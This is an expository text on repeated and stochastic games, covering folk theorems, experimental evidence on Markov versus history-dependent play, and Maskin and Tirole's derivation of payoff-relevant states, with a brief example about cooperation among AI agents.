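Some intuitive punishments are not credible. Tit-for-tat, for example, starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last action. If both players use it and both have just defected, they keep defecting for ever. If δ is above 1/4, Ada could do better by cooperating once, which would put them on the alternating schedule. If δ is 1/4 or below, tit-for-tat does not deter a first defection, because that requires δ to be at least 2/3. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore never in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game, though the rule often appears in experiments.

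### Folk theorems

To compare payoffs at different discount factors, we again use weighted averages instead of totals. Ada can guarantee herself an average of 1 by always defecting, and Ben can hold her to 1 by doing the same, so 1 is her minmax payoff. The feasible payoffs are the mixtures of the four entries in the table.

The folk theorem for repeated games states that players who are patient enough can reach nearly every feasible payoff that gives each of them more than their minmax payoff. Renault and Ziliotto trace it to work by Aumann and Shapley and by Rubinstein in the 1970s, and credit Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) with the version for subgame-perfect equilibrium.

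The proof is short for the prisoner's dilemma. The players follow a schedule of actions that keeps averaging close to a chosen target payoff, which is above 1 for both of them. If either player departs from the schedule, both defect forever. The player who departs gains at most a few units once, then loses about the difference between the target and 1, on average, in all later periods. This loss outweighs the gain when δ is close enough to 1.

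Some of these equilibria are very unequal. If Ben always cooperates and Ada defects in two periods out of three, she averages 4⅓ and he averages 1. If she defects slightly less often, Ben averages a little more than 1, and he will accept this if he is patient.

In other games, punishing a player can also hurt the punishers, so the strategies in the proof must reward them for carrying out the punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem applies to all but exceptional payoff tables, and Wen (1994) extended it to the exceptions by changing the definition of the minmax.

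On a graph with Ada's payoff on one axis and Ben's on the other, the folk theorem payoffs fill a region with corners at (1, 1), (4⅓, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4⅓). The only Markov equilibrium gives the payoffs (1, 1), the worst point in the region for both players.

With several states, a punishment that is available in one state may be impossible in another. Dutta's folk theorem for stochastic games (1995) handles this, in Renault and Ziliotto's summary, with three assumptions:

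- The players can reach the same long-run payoffs from every initial state.
- These payoffs have full dimension, which for two players means that they fill an area and not just a line.
- Each player's long-run minmax is the same from every initial state.

Sufficiently patient players can then reach nearly every feasible long-run payoff above the minmax. The pasture game of the two herders meets all three conditions. Starting on a bare pasture delays them by only one period. In the long run they average 8 each if both always graze lightly and 3 each if both always graze heavily. If only one always grazes heavily, that herder averages 6½ and the other 0. Each can guarantee 3 by always grazing heavily, so patient herders can reach nearly any mixture of these payoffs that gives both more than 3.

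Stationary equilibria reach very little of that region, but they can reach its best point. With δ = 1/2, heavy grazing was the only Markov equilibrium. A herder who deviates from light grazing earns 13 and then nothing for a period, instead of 8 in both periods. When δ is at least 5/8, she gains nothing by deviating, so permanent light grazing is a Markov perfect equilibrium without any threats. Permanent heavy grazing remains an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, both herders randomize, and their probability of grazing lightly approaches 6/7 as δ approaches 1. The average payoffs in the three equilibria approach 8, 3 and 6, so stationary equilibria reach only three points in the area that unrestricted equilibria fill. Strategies that depend on the date can reach other payoffs on the line between 3 and 8, for example by switching from heavy to light grazing on a fixed day.

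The share of payoffs that a restriction excludes is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms the players. Patient herders lose nearly all their equilibria but can keep the one they both like best, whereas players of the prisoner's dilemma cannot keep their best one because defecting does not change the physical state in a way that makes the future worse.

Two papers from 2011 extended the theory to imperfect public monitoring, where players see only a public signal of what the others did. Fudenberg and Yamamoto assume that, whatever any one player does, the others can move the game to any state with positive probability, possibly after many periods. Ben can do this in the pasture game by grazing heavily, since a bare pasture is always lush again a period later. Hörner, Sugaya, Takahashi and Vieille compute the limit of the equilibrium payoffs when that limit does not depend on the initial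 state. This holds, for example, if play keeps returning to every state under any Markov strategies. The pasture game does not meet that condition, because the grass stays lush for ever if both players graze lightly, but its limit is still the same from both states.

All these conditions exclude games with several absorbing states that lead to different equilibrium payoffs. Renault and Ziliotto built an example of such a game. Ada first chooses whether to stop or go on. If she stops, she gets 1/2 and Ben gets 0 in every period. If she goes on, Ben chooses whether to stop or go on. If he stops, he gets 1/2 and Ada gets 0 from then on. If both go on, they have to coordinate. One matching pair of actions gives Ada 1 and Ben 0, and they then choose again. The other matching pair gives Ada 0 and Ben 1 forever, and a mismatch gives both −1 forever.

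Neither player will go on for less than 1/2, and their payoffs never add up to more than 1, so to go on they must split a total of 1 equally. They do this by playing Ada's favourite pair for N periods and then Ben's, where the discount factor δ satisfies δ^N = 1/2. When δ is about 0.990005, N = 69 works. When δ is 0.99, no whole number works, so Ada stops at once and Ben earns nothing. As δ approaches 1, the set of equilibrium payoffs keeps switching between a single point and a line segment, so it has no limit for a folk theorem to describe.

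Players need only know the date to achieve the equal split. Markov strategies that use the date therefore preserve every equilibrium payoff in this game, but stationary strategies cannot produce the equal split. Renault and Ziliotto also prove that in every finite two-player stochastic game, the set of stationary equilibrium payoffs converges as δ approaches 1. They regard its limit as the natural outcome for extremely patient players in examples like this one, which is an argument for restricting attention to stationary strategies.

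### A known last period

The folk theorem requires that the players never reach a period they know to be the last. Suppose Ada and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 1,000 times. In the last round both defect whatever has happened, since no rounds remain. In round 999 they know their actions cannot affect the last round, so both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. More generally, if the stage game (the game played in a single period) has only one equilibrium, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the finitely repeated game is to play that equilibrium in every period. This repeated play is Markov, so restricting players to Markov strategies rules out no subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs or distributions of play.

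In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, even Nash equilibrium, which does not require threats to be credible, leaves only defection on the path of play. The textbook proof in *Reputation and Repeated Games* rules out one class of strategies after another. In outline, both players defect and earn 1 per round after the last round in which either might cooperate. A player who was going to cooperate in that last round could instead defect in it and in every later round. She would gain at least 1 immediately and still earn at least 1 in each later round.

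Whether players can cooperate in equilibrium depends more on whether they know which round is the last than on the game's expected length. The trigger strategy sustains cooperation in a game that continues with probability 1/2 after each round, which lasts only two rounds on average, while no cooperation is possible in a game known to last exactly 1,000 rounds.

Backward induction can also remove threats when the state changes. If the herders with δ = 1/2 know the last date, heavy grazing is the only equilibrium on a lush pasture at that date. A lush pasture is then worth 6 more than a bare one, but the difference would have to be 10 to justify light grazing one period earlier. The difference stays below 10 at all earlier dates, so the herders always graze a lush pasture heavily, and restricting them to Markov strategies does not lower their equilibrium payoffs.

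If the last period has several equilibria, however, players can use the choice among them as a reward. *History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-step example in a study of how AI agents could delegate tasks to one another. At step 1, agent A can help agent B, which lowers A's payoff by 0.1 and raises B's by 1. At step 2, B can give A a reward of 9. B's own payoff at step 2 is 0 or 10 with equal probability, whatever either agent does.

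If B rewards A only in return for help, A helps, and the expected returns are 8.9 for A and 6 for B. Under a Markov policy, B cannot base the reward on what A did, so A never helps. B then earns exactly 5 in every equilibrium, while A earns 0, 4.5 or 9, depending on whether B gives the reward in neither, one or both of the possible states. Without randomization, policies that depend on history raise B's highest equilibrium return from 5 to 6 and the highest joint return from 14 to 14.9. A's highest return stays at 9 because A does best when B gives the reward unconditionally.

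The example depends on B getting the same payoff whether or not it rewards A. B is therefore willing to reward A after help and to refuse otherwise. If rewarding A lowered B's payoff by even 0.01, B would never do it in the last step, A would not help, and the Markov and history-dependent equilibria would coincide.

Lu and colleagues also tested two learning agents that took turns over 20 steps, where helping cost 1 and earned the other agent 100. Trained separately on the current state and date, the agents never helped, as backward induction predicts. Once the agents could pay each other and their money balances became part of the state, they helped at every turn and earned 990 each. But the payments added enforcement as well as a record of the past, because an agent that accepted one was bound by contract to help.

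### Experiments with a changing state

Experimenters replace discounting with a random ending. For risk-neutral subjects, a 0.75 chance that the match continues acts as a discount factor of 0.75. Vespa and Wilson (2019), in *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, note that in the many experiments on the one-state prisoner's dilemma, subjects cooperate more when the future counts for more, and less when they know which period is the last. Most play in these experiments fits one of three rules: always defect, the trigger strategy and tit-for-tat. The trigger strategy and tit-for-tat use history, but subjects had no changing state to respond to.

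In *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, Emanuel Vespa (2020) had subjects share a resource whose stock depends on past extraction and has no upper limit. If the players hold back, they keep moving to states with higher payoffs. Strategies that punish overuse can support the efficient outcome, but subjects found it hard to cooperate. The most common behaviour fitted equilibrium Markov strategies even when cooperation offered large gains, although those strategies became somewhat less common as the gains grew.

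A much smaller game gave nearly the opposite result. Vespa and Wilson (2017), in *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, added a single state to the prisoner's dilemma. Their payoffs, in US cents, were:

| State | Both cooperate | One defects (defector, cooperator) | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 each | 125, 30 | 60 each |
| High | 200 each | 280, 130 | 190 each |

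A match starts in the low state and moves to the high state when both players cooperate. It returns to the low state only when both defect. In the only symmetric pure-strategy Markov perfect equilibrium, players cooperate in the low state and defect in the high one, so they alternate between the states and average about 139 cents. Permanent cooperation averages 175 cents, and a trigger strategy that returns to the Markov equilibrium after any deviation can sustain it at δ = 0.75.

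Vespa and Wilson ran this main game and seven variations with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each version had 42 subjects, except for one with 56, for a total of 350. Subjects played 15 matches with changing anonymous partners and made at least five choices in each match. To estimate how many people used each strategy, the researchers listed ten simple strategies and calculated which mixture of them, allowing for occasional mistakes, made the choices in the last five matches most likely.

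Three variations kept the basic conflict. One cut the payoff of 280 to 250. Another sent the game back to the low state after any defection. A third added small random shocks to the payoffs, raising the number of states from 2 to 22. In two others, the players could not influence the state, which either changed by chance or stayed fixed for the whole match. In the last two, the players' actions still affected the state, but each player's payoff within a period depended only on her own action, as when two fleets fish from the same stock. These fishery versions differed in whether defecting in the high state paid 190 or 280.

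Adding up the estimates by type of rule gives these shares, in percent:

| Version | Markov equilibrium strategy | Other Markov strategy | History-dependent strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main game | 21 | 14 | 65 |
| 280 cut to 250 | 6 | 21 | 73 |
| Any defection ends the high state | 6 | 25 | 69 |
| Payoff shocks, 22 states | 14 | 37 | 49 |
| State moves by chance | 58 | 7 | 34 |
| State fixed at low | 31 | 10 | 59 |
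| State fixed at high | 56 | 2 | 42 |
| Fishery, defecting pays 190 | 36 | 13 | 51 |
| Fishery, defecting pays 280 | 70 | 9 | 21 |

These shares probably understate the use of history in the first four rows. Most of the "other" Markov play there is unconditional cooperation. Vespa and Wilson warn that this is hard to distinguish from a trigger strategy whose user never met a defection, or from a forgiving rule that responds only after several defections.

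So most subjects in the main game responded to history, even though they also had a real state to respond to. The versions with more Markov play were also those in which players had less to gain from using history. When the state moved by chance, no threat could sustain joint cooperation in the high state. In the fishery versions, the best symmetric equilibrium was already Markov, and players could improve on it only by taking turns to cooperate. The results therefore do not show that people generally prefer simple rules.

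Vespa and Wilson proposed an index to predict when people will settle on the Markov equilibrium. In the main game, a player whose partner uses the trigger strategy averages 175 cents by using it too, and 162.7 by playing the Markov equilibrium strategy. If the partner plays the Markov equilibrium strategy, the player averages 134.6 cents with the trigger strategy and 138.6 with the Markov one. The trigger strategy is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks the partner is at least 25% likely to use it. In versions where this threshold was higher, subjects cooperated less often at the point where the two strategies first call for different actions. But Vespa and Wilson designed the index after seeing these results, so it still needs a test on new data.

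Their 2019 experiment put 252 students from the same university through six versions of a similar game. Permanent defection was now the only Markov perfect equilibrium in pure strategies in every version. The researchers varied what moved the state and how tempting it was to defect in the high state. In the last five matches, subjects cooperated at these rates:

| What moves the state | Lower temptation | Higher temptation |
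|---|---|---|
| The players' actions | 63% | 61% |
| Chance | 56% | 38% |
| Nothing, state fixed | 60% | 35% |

The two low figures come from the versions in which no equilibrium supports cooperation in the high state. When the players' actions affected the state, a trigger strategy could still support cooperation there despite the higher temptation, and cooperation barely fell.

The most direct evidence that subjects used history is how they reacted to their partners. In the versions where actions moved the state, Vespa and Wilson looked at subjects who cooperated in periods 1 and 2 and whose partners cooperated in period 1. If the partner also cooperated in period 2, about 96% of these subjects cooperated in period 3. If the partner defected, only 24% did so under the lower temptation and 17% under the higher one. The state in period 3 was high in both cases, so a subject using a Markov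 strategy would have acted the same way in each.

Across all six versions, the best history-dependent equilibrium matched 81% of choices in the first five periods of a match. Permanent defection matched 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from random choice. Even the best-fitting Markov rule in each version, equilibrium or not, matched only 62% on average. These are shares of choices, not of people, so they are not comparable with the shares estimated in 2017. The 2019 study confirms that history matters in small games, but it is a follow-up by the same two researchers, not an independent replication.

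The contrast with the common-pool experiment may have to do with the number of states. In their review of earlier work, Vespa and Wilson found that equilibrium Markov strategies approximate behaviour well in several games with many states. Yet the 22-state version of their own game did not produce more Markov equilibrium play. Its extra states came from random shocks, which don't make it much harder to predict what a partner will do later. Vespa and Wilson left for later work the case in which players can reach many more states through their own actions.

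A breakdown of cooperation in one state can also spread to another. In the 2019 versions where chance moved the state, players could always have sustained cooperation in the low state alone. But of the pairs who cooperated in period 1 and were in the low state in period 5, 79% were still cooperating under the lower temptation and 43% under the higher one. Many had defected in the high state in between and did not return to cooperation. Vespa and Wilson suggest that one reason may be uncertainty about how the partner would behave in the high state. In a game with many states, players face more situations in which they have not seen how their partner behaves, which could push them towards Markov play even where history-dependent strategies would earn them more.

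## How Maskin and Tirole derive the state from the game

In the games so far, the state was part of the game's description, such as whether a pasture was lush or bare, or whether a search game was open or closed. An economist who builds a new model has to define the state, and that definition determines which strategies count as Markov.

An analyst can turn the trigger strategy of the repeated prisoner's dilemma into a Markov strategy. Doraszelski and Escobar (2010), in *A theory of regular Markov perfect equilibria in dynamic stochastic games*, do this with two states, "on" and "off". Play starts in "on", stays there while both players cooperate, and moves to "off" for good after any defection. Payoffs are the same in both states. Cooperating in "on" and defecting in "off" depends only on the current state, but it is equivalent to the trigger strategy. In the extreme case, an analyst could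 treat every history as a separate state. Gitmez (2017) remarks in *Recitation 6 Notes*, a handout for an MIT course, that this makes everything Markov in an uninteresting way.

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, discuss the same objection using the example of a chain store that faces a possible entrant in every period. They label the game "f" as long as the store has fought every entrant and "a" once it has accommodated one. The label doesn't affect anyone's payoffs, but if it counts as part of the state, there is a Markov equilibrium in which entrants stay out for fear of a fight. Without the label, the only Markov equilibrium has entry and accommodation in every period.

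According to Maskin and Tirole, economists had mostly decided case by case which variables to include in the state. Their 2001 paper instead defines the state using only the players' actions and payoffs.

### Sorting histories into cells

Maskin and Tirole start from a game without a state. Each player has a utility for every complete sequence of actions, and chance is an extra player with a fixed randomized strategy. Everyone sees all past actions, and a history is just the list of those actions.

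A partition puts each history at a given date into exactly one cell. A strategy respects the partition if it prescribes the same choice or randomization after every history in a cell. The larger the cells, the less a player has to remember. If every cell of one partition lies inside a cell of another, the partition with the larger cells is coarser.

A partition is consistent if it meets two conditions for any two histories in the same cell:

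- Every player has the same actions available after both histories, now and after any further moves.
- If all the other players' strategies respect the partition, each player has the same preferences over her own continuation strategies after both histories.

"The same preferences" covers gambles as well as certain outcomes. Expected utility after one history must therefore be a positive multiple of expected utility after the other, plus a constant.

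Several partitions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma are consistent. The finest one gives every history its own cell, and it is consistent because no cell contains two histories to compare. Another sorts histories by whether anyone has ever defected. If Ben's choices depend only on the date and on that fact, Ada has the same preferences after any two histories in a cell, because the histories differ only in payoffs she has already received. A third partition puts all histories of the same length in one cell. If Ben's choices depend only on the date, nothing in the past affects what Ada should do next.

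Trigger strategies depend on whether anyone has defected, and dividing histories that way gives a consistent partition, so consistency alone does not rule them out. Maskin and Tirole rule them out by choosing the coarsest consistent partition, which in this game puts all histories at a given date in a single cell. The cells of that partition are the payoff-relevant states, and a Markov strategy is one that prescribes the same behavior after every history in a cell.

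In the herders' game, a single cell would be too coarse. If Ben always grazes heavily, Ada strictly prefers heavy grazing on a lush pasture but is indifferent on a bare one, so histories that end with a lush pasture need a different cell from those that end with a bare one. Two histories that both end with a lush pasture can share a cell. The definition therefore yields the same two states used in the description of the game.

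### Why there is only one coarsest partition

Maskin and Tirole prove that a game has only one consistent partition that cannot be made coarser without losing consistency. This needs proof because two partitions can each be coarser than the other in some places, which could leave a game with several such partitions.

Two histories are linked if at least one consistent partition puts them in the same cell. The merged partition puts two histories in the same cell whenever a chain of links connects them. At date 3 of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one partition might record only the last pair of actions, and another only whether anyone has ever defected. The first links "both cooperated twice" with "both defected, then both cooperated", and the second links the latter with "both cooperated, then both defected". Chains like this connect all the histories at date 3, so the merged partition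 has one cell there.

Suppose Ben's strategy respects the merged partition. Then it also respects every consistent partition, because each of their cells lies inside a merged cell. Ada's preferences are therefore the same at both ends of every link, and hence of every chain, so the merged partition is consistent. Since it was built from all the consistent partitions, it is at least as coarse as each of them, which makes it the unique coarsest consistent partition.

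The proof works because when a player's opponents condition on less of the history, that player has less to keep track of too.

### When players remember different things

The proof uses one partition for all players, but players sometimes need different ones. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, Ada chooses A, B or C, and then Ben and a third player, Cleo, move simultaneously. Ben faces the same decision problem after A and B but a different one after C. Cleo faces the same problem after B and C but a different one after A. Ben's partition can therefore group A with B, while Cleo's can group B with C.

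This is possible only because neither Ben's nor Cleo's action affects the other's preferences. If Cleo's action did matter to Ben, he would want to know whether Ada had chosen A or B, since Cleo might respond differently to them. Maskin and Tirole call a game simultaneous-nondegenerate if any player who moves can always change the decision problem of anyone else who moves in the same period. In such a game, all players who move in a period must have the same partition. Other games still have a unique coarsest list of partitions, one for each player.

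A player may also need a fact that an earlier player could ignore. Suppose Ada chooses U or D, then Ben moves, and then Cleo. Ben's decision problem does not depend on Ada's choice, but Cleo's does, so Ada's choice is irrelevant in the second period and relevant in the third. This example, too, works only because an interaction is missing, since Ben does not care what Cleo does. If he did, he would need to know Ada's choice to predict Cleo's.

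To rule this out, Maskin and Tirole add the condition that players who move in the next period can affect the decision problem of those who move now. Two histories in the same cell then still share a cell after any common action, so no player needs information that an earlier player could ignore. They find that most economic applications of Markov equilibrium meet this condition.

### A test for two histories

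Finding the coarsest partition directly would mean checking preferences against every strategy the others might use. Maskin and Tirole give a shortcut. Let h and h′ be two histories of the same length with the same available actions, and let f be a complete list of everyone's actions from now on. The histories belong in the same cell if, for every player i, there is a number α > 0 and a term k such that

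u(h′, f) = α · u(h, f) + k(the other players' current actions) for every f

where u is player i's utility. The factor α and the term k may differ between players, but neither may depend on player i's own actions.

In one example, Ada's possible payoffs are 0 and 1 after one history, and 8, 6, −3 and −1 after another. The following arrangement uses those numbers, with Ada choosing the row and Ben the column in a single last period:

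| | After h: L | After h: R | After h′: L | After h′: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 | 8 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 6 | −1 |

Ada's payoffs after h′ are twice those after h, plus 6 if Ben plays L and minus 3 if he plays R. After h′ she would much rather he played L, but she cannot influence his choice because they move simultaneously. If Ben plays L with probability 0.6, T is better than B by 0.2 after h and by 0.4 after h′. Whatever he does, she ranks T and B the same way after both histories, so if Ben's payoffs pass the test too, the two histories are the same state.

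The test does not allow k to depend on the others' later actions, because those may respond to what Ada does now. Suppose Ada picks T or B today, and tomorrow Ben will want to answer T with L and B with R. After h, T followed by L is worth 2 to her and B followed by R is worth 1, so she picks T. Suppose her payoffs after h′ are the same, except that they are 2 lower whenever Ben plays L and 1 higher whenever he plays R. The two sequences are then worth 0 and 2, so she picks B, even though the change in her payoffs depends only on Ben's action.

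The test can also separate histories that belong together. It separates A and B if Cleo's action adds a different amount to Ben's payoff after A than after B, even when nothing Ben does can change Cleo's decision problem. In that case he can treat her Markov strategy as given, so the difference does not matter to him. Maskin and Tirole show that the test yields the coarsest partition if players can always influence the decision problems of those who move next and a mild condition holds: for any two plans of the others, a player can find replies after the two histories that give her equal payoffs.

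Equivalence here requires the same preferences over all actions, including bad ones. Mertens proposed comparing only the best replies. Maskin and Tirole call the choice between the two a matter of taste and report that both give the same equilibria in every economic application they have seen.

### A saver whose wealth is not a state

Wealth looks like an obvious state variable in a model of saving, but Gitmez gives a case in which it drops out. A consumer with wealth A decides each period what fraction x to consume, and the rest earns interest at rate r. In each period she values her consumption now and later as

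log c(0) + β·[δ·log c(1) + δ²·log c(2) + …]

with β below 1. She discounts everything after today by the extra factor β, so she always wants to start saving tomorrow. Her selves at different dates disagree, and the model treats them as different players.

If the selves consume the fractions x(0), x(1) and so on, consumption two periods ahead is

A · (1 + r)² · (1 − x(0)) · (1 − x(1)) · x(2)

and the other periods work in the same way. The logarithm turns the product into a sum in which log A stands alone. Changing wealth from A to A′ therefore adds (log A′ − log A)·(1 + βδ/(1 − δ)) to her utility, whatever any self does. This passes the test with α = 1 and a constant k. All histories of the same length are equivalent, so a Markov strategy cannot depend on wealth.

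The Markov equilibrium is now easy to find. Later selves do not respond to today's choice, which affects today's utility only through log x + (βδ/(1 − δ))·log(1 − x). The maximum is at

x = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + βδ)

With δ = 0.9 and β = 1/2, every self consumes 2/11 of her wealth, or about 18%.

This consumer would do better if her selves could condition on past consumption. Suppose each self consumes 11% as long as all earlier selves did so, and 2/11 otherwise. The best a self can do by deviating is to consume 2/11 today, after which all later selves do the same. Compared with that, sticking to 11% benefits her as much as a 20% rise in consumption in every period would, so the plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The Markov restriction rules out this plan and leaves every self worse off by her own preferences.

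The result depends on how the modeller labels actions. If a self chose an amount of money instead of a fraction, a richer self would have options that a poorer one lacks. The two histories would then fail the condition on available actions, and wealth would again be part of the state. Maskin and Tirole mention that their definition could allow for relabelled actions. They leave this out for simplicity and because it rarely matters in applications, although it does here.

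How actions are defined also matters in Gitmez's model of fishermen with logarithmic utility, who share a stock that grows at a fixed rate. If they choose amounts, the stock is payoff-relevant, and they can use it to make threats, such as catching everything tomorrow unless exactly 137 fish remain. This strategy is Markov, even though its purpose is to punish past overfishing. Random variation in the stock sometimes prevents such threats, but he knows of no general rule that it always does. If the fishermen choose shares of the stock instead, logarithmic utility removes the stock from the state, as it did with wealth, and the threat is no longer Markov.

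### Dropping the date and allowing infinitely many actions

So far each cell has contained histories of a single length, so Markov strategies could depend on the date. For games that look the same from every date onwards, Maskin and Tirole also allow histories of different lengths to share a cell. Strategies that respect the coarsest consistent partition of this kind are stationary. Discounting does not prevent histories of different lengths from sharing a cell, because the payoffs that follow them may differ by a positive factor. In the prisoner's dilemma, a given future is worth δ² times as much if it starts two periods later, but Ada ranks her options the same way. Histories of all lengths then form one cell. If payoffs follow a cycle, such as the seasons, a stationary strategy may still depend on the position in the cycle.

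The original uniqueness proof has a gap in these cases because it assumes there are finitely many histories to sort. That assumption fails if a firm can choose any price or if histories of all lengths may share a cell. Maskin and Tirole sketched an argument that a maximally coarse partition exists with continuous actions, but left open whether there might be several. Greinecker (2009), in *Payoff-Relevant States in Dynamic Games with Infinite Action Spaces*, closed the gap with a theorem on partitions that Ore published in 1942. Any family of partitions of any set, finite or infinite, has a finest partition that is coarser than all of them. Two elements share a cell in it exactly when a finite chain connects them. Because each chain is finite even when the family is infinite, one can compare preferences link by link as before.

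Greinecker proves the result for strategies without randomization and explains that it extends to randomized strategies as long as they determine the probabilities of all sequences of play. The result does not extend to differential games, in which players act in continuous time, because some strategy profiles in those games do not determine what happens.

### Three reasons to ignore the rest of history

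A unique state does not by itself give players a reason to ignore everything else. Maskin and Tirole offer three reasons.

Markov strategies are the simplest ones consistent with rationality. If the players used a coarser partition of histories, someone would sometimes gain by distinguishing two histories in the same cell. In a trigger strategy, each player watches for past defections only because the other does. Maskin and Tirole call this "bootstrapping". They do not dismiss it, but argue that its opposite deserves equal study. Rubinstein had objected that stationary strategies also make players' beliefs implausibly passive, which matters most in bargaining. Markov strategies can also be only slightly simpler than the alternatives. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trigger strategy requires a player to remember only whether anyone has defected, and most of Vespa and Wilson's subjects managed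 to use history in a game of similar size.

The next reason is that the past should not affect play once it no longer affects the players' situation. Subgame perfection allows players to choose different equilibria after two histories that leave them in the same situation, while the Markov restriction requires them to play equivalent subgames in the same way. Harsanyi and Selten, in their 1988 book on choosing among equilibria, regarded a similar requirement as indispensable. Their version is weaker in one respect, because it counts subgames as equivalent only if their payoffs differ by no more than a factor and a constant. It would therefore treat the two histories in the table above as different. But it allows equivalent subgames to have different labels for their actions.

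The restriction to Markov strategies is a principle for selecting equilibria, and it does not follow from the players' self-interest. A herder who punishes overgrazing is replying optimally to the other herder's strategy, so she has no reason to ignore past overgrazing. Bhaskar and colleagues also find few principled strategic reasons for the restriction in the literature, and they propose one based on short memories and small private payoff shocks.

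Finally, minor causes should have minor effects. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single defection leaves all future payoffs unchanged, yet under the trigger strategy it ends cooperation forever. The Markov restriction prevents this by not letting behaviour depend on events that have no effect on future payoffs. However, it doesn't limit how much behaviour can change in response to an event that has a tiny effect on them.

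### When every detail of the past matters

The most serious difficulty with the definition is that a tiny change in payoffs can make equivalent histories count as different states. Suppose that Ben's payoffs from three actions are 0, 1 and 2 after one history, and 5, 7 and 9 after another. The second set is twice the first plus 5, so the histories are equivalent. If the 7 becomes 7.01, Ben still ranks the actions in the same order, but he now prefers the middle one to a coin toss between the other two, where before he was indifferent. The second set can no longer be obtained from the first by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, so the histories are different states. If Ben had only two actions and strictly preferred one, a small enough change in payoffs would leave the histories equivalent.

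When players have three or more actions, two histories are therefore exactly equivalent only by coincidence. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that for generic payoffs, meaning all but exceptional ones, every history in such games is a separate state. Taken literally, the Markov restriction then excludes no strategies, so Markov perfect equilibrium is the same as subgame-perfect equilibrium.

A small change can have this effect in the prisoner's dilemma too. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 3 until someone defects and 2.999 afterwards. Whether anyone has defected is now payoff-relevant, so the trigger strategy is Markov. For δ = 0.9 it is still an equilibrium by a wide margin, so the change of 0.001 restores the cooperation that the Markov restriction ruled out.

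Maskin and Tirole respond by applying the principle of minor causes directly. In the changed game, they would keep only the equilibria that are close to a Markov perfect equilibrium of the original game. This rule keeps permanent defection and excludes the trigger strategy. An analyst who knows which payoff differences are negligible can therefore preserve the purpose of the restriction.

But this reintroduces some of the judgement that the definition was meant to remove. The analyst cannot tell from the changed game's payoffs alone that 2.999 should be treated as 3, and so has to decide which simpler game the changed one approximates. This decision is easier to defend than a free choice of state, because the analyst must show that the neglected payoff differences are small.

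### A game in which the equilibrium jumps

The response also requires that the changed game have an equilibrium close to the original one. Maskin and Tirole describe a sequence of two-player games in which it does not. Ada chooses U or D, Ben sees her choice, and he then picks L or R. These payoffs fit their description, with Ada's first and m a large number:

| | Ben picks L | Ben picks R |
|---|---|---|
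| Ada chose U | 1, 1/m | 0, 0 |
| Ada chose D | 3/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 + 1/m |

Ben prefers L after U and R after D, by 1/m in each case. Ada gets 1 from U and 1/2 from D, so she chooses U. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and it gives Ada 1 and Ben 1/m.

As m grows, 1/m shrinks to 0, and in the limit Ben gets 0 after U and 1 after D, whatever he picks. His payoffs after the two histories differ only by a constant, so the histories are the same state, and a Markov strategy must pick L with the same probability after both. Against any such strategy, D earns Ada 1/2 more than U. She therefore chooses D in every Markov perfect equilibrium of the limit game, and Ben's payoff jumps from nearly 0 to 1. Ada's payoff can be anything from 1/2 to 3/2, depending on how Ben randomizes.

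The old equilibrium is still subgame-perfect in the limit game, since Ben is indifferent and can pick L after U and R after D. But it is no longer Markov, because he no longer has a reason to treat the two histories differently. Lengthening the horizon does not cause this problem, because adding periods can only give players more to remember. A limit of Markov equilibria of finite games is therefore still Markov as the horizon grows. Maskin and Tirole use this fact to prove that a Markov perfect equilibrium exists in discounted games with an infinite horizon and finite action sets.

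The jump depends on Ben being exactly indifferent in the limit. Suppose he gets an extra 0.1 from L after either history. Then, for every m above 10, he picks L whatever Ada did, so she chooses D and earns 3/2. The limit game has the same equilibrium, so there is no jump.

### Which equilibria survive small changes in payoffs

Maskin and Tirole prove that such jumps are exceptional in games with finitely many periods and actions. For almost all payoffs that lead to a given Markov partition, the game has finitely many Markov perfect equilibria, and each one is robust, meaning that every game with close enough payoffs has a Markov perfect equilibrium with nearly the same strategies. "Almost all" means an open and dense set, so these properties survive small changes in payoffs, and any game that lacks them is arbitrarily close to one that has them. Maskin and Tirole fix the partition because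 a theorem about generic payoffs in general would cover only games in which every history is its own state.

The proof is by induction on the number of periods. For one-period games, Wu and Jiang showed in 1962 that all Nash equilibria are generically robust, and Harsanyi showed in 1973 that there are generically finitely many. In a longer game, once we know how play will continue after each first move, the first period is a one-period game, and these results apply to it. A small change in payoffs moves the continuation equilibria only slightly, so the first-period game also changes only slightly.

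The nearby strategies must also be Markov in the changed game. A small enough change can split a cell of the partition but cannot merge two cells, because the payoffs of histories that were not equivalent differed by some definite amount even after rescaling, and the change is too small to remove that difference. Every strategy that depended only on the cells of the old partition therefore depends only on the cells of the new one.

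The theorem guarantees that the changed game has an equilibrium near each original one. The changed game can also have equilibria far from all the original ones, as the trigger strategy with payoffs of 3 and 2.999 shows. The principle of minor causes has to exclude those separately.

The theorem also doesn't cover infinite horizons, which most of the games so far have. Haller and Lagunoff (1999) proved in *Genericity and Markovian Behavior in Stochastic Games* that stochastic games with finitely many states and actions have finitely many Markov perfect equilibria for almost all payoffs. Doraszelski and Escobar proved that these equilibria, which they take to be stationary, are also generically robust to small changes in the game, including changes in the discount factors and transition probabilities. Like Shapley, they treat each state as a one-period game. An equilibrium then solves a system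 of equations, and for almost all payoffs the solution changes smoothly with the game.

Doraszelski and Escobar note that neither their result nor Maskin and Tirole's implies the other. Doraszelski and Escobar fix the states in advance and let payoffs change only as functions of the current state and actions. Such changes cannot make history that the state omits payoff-relevant, whereas the change from 3 to 2.999 did. Neither theorem therefore covers an infinite game in which small payoff changes create new states.

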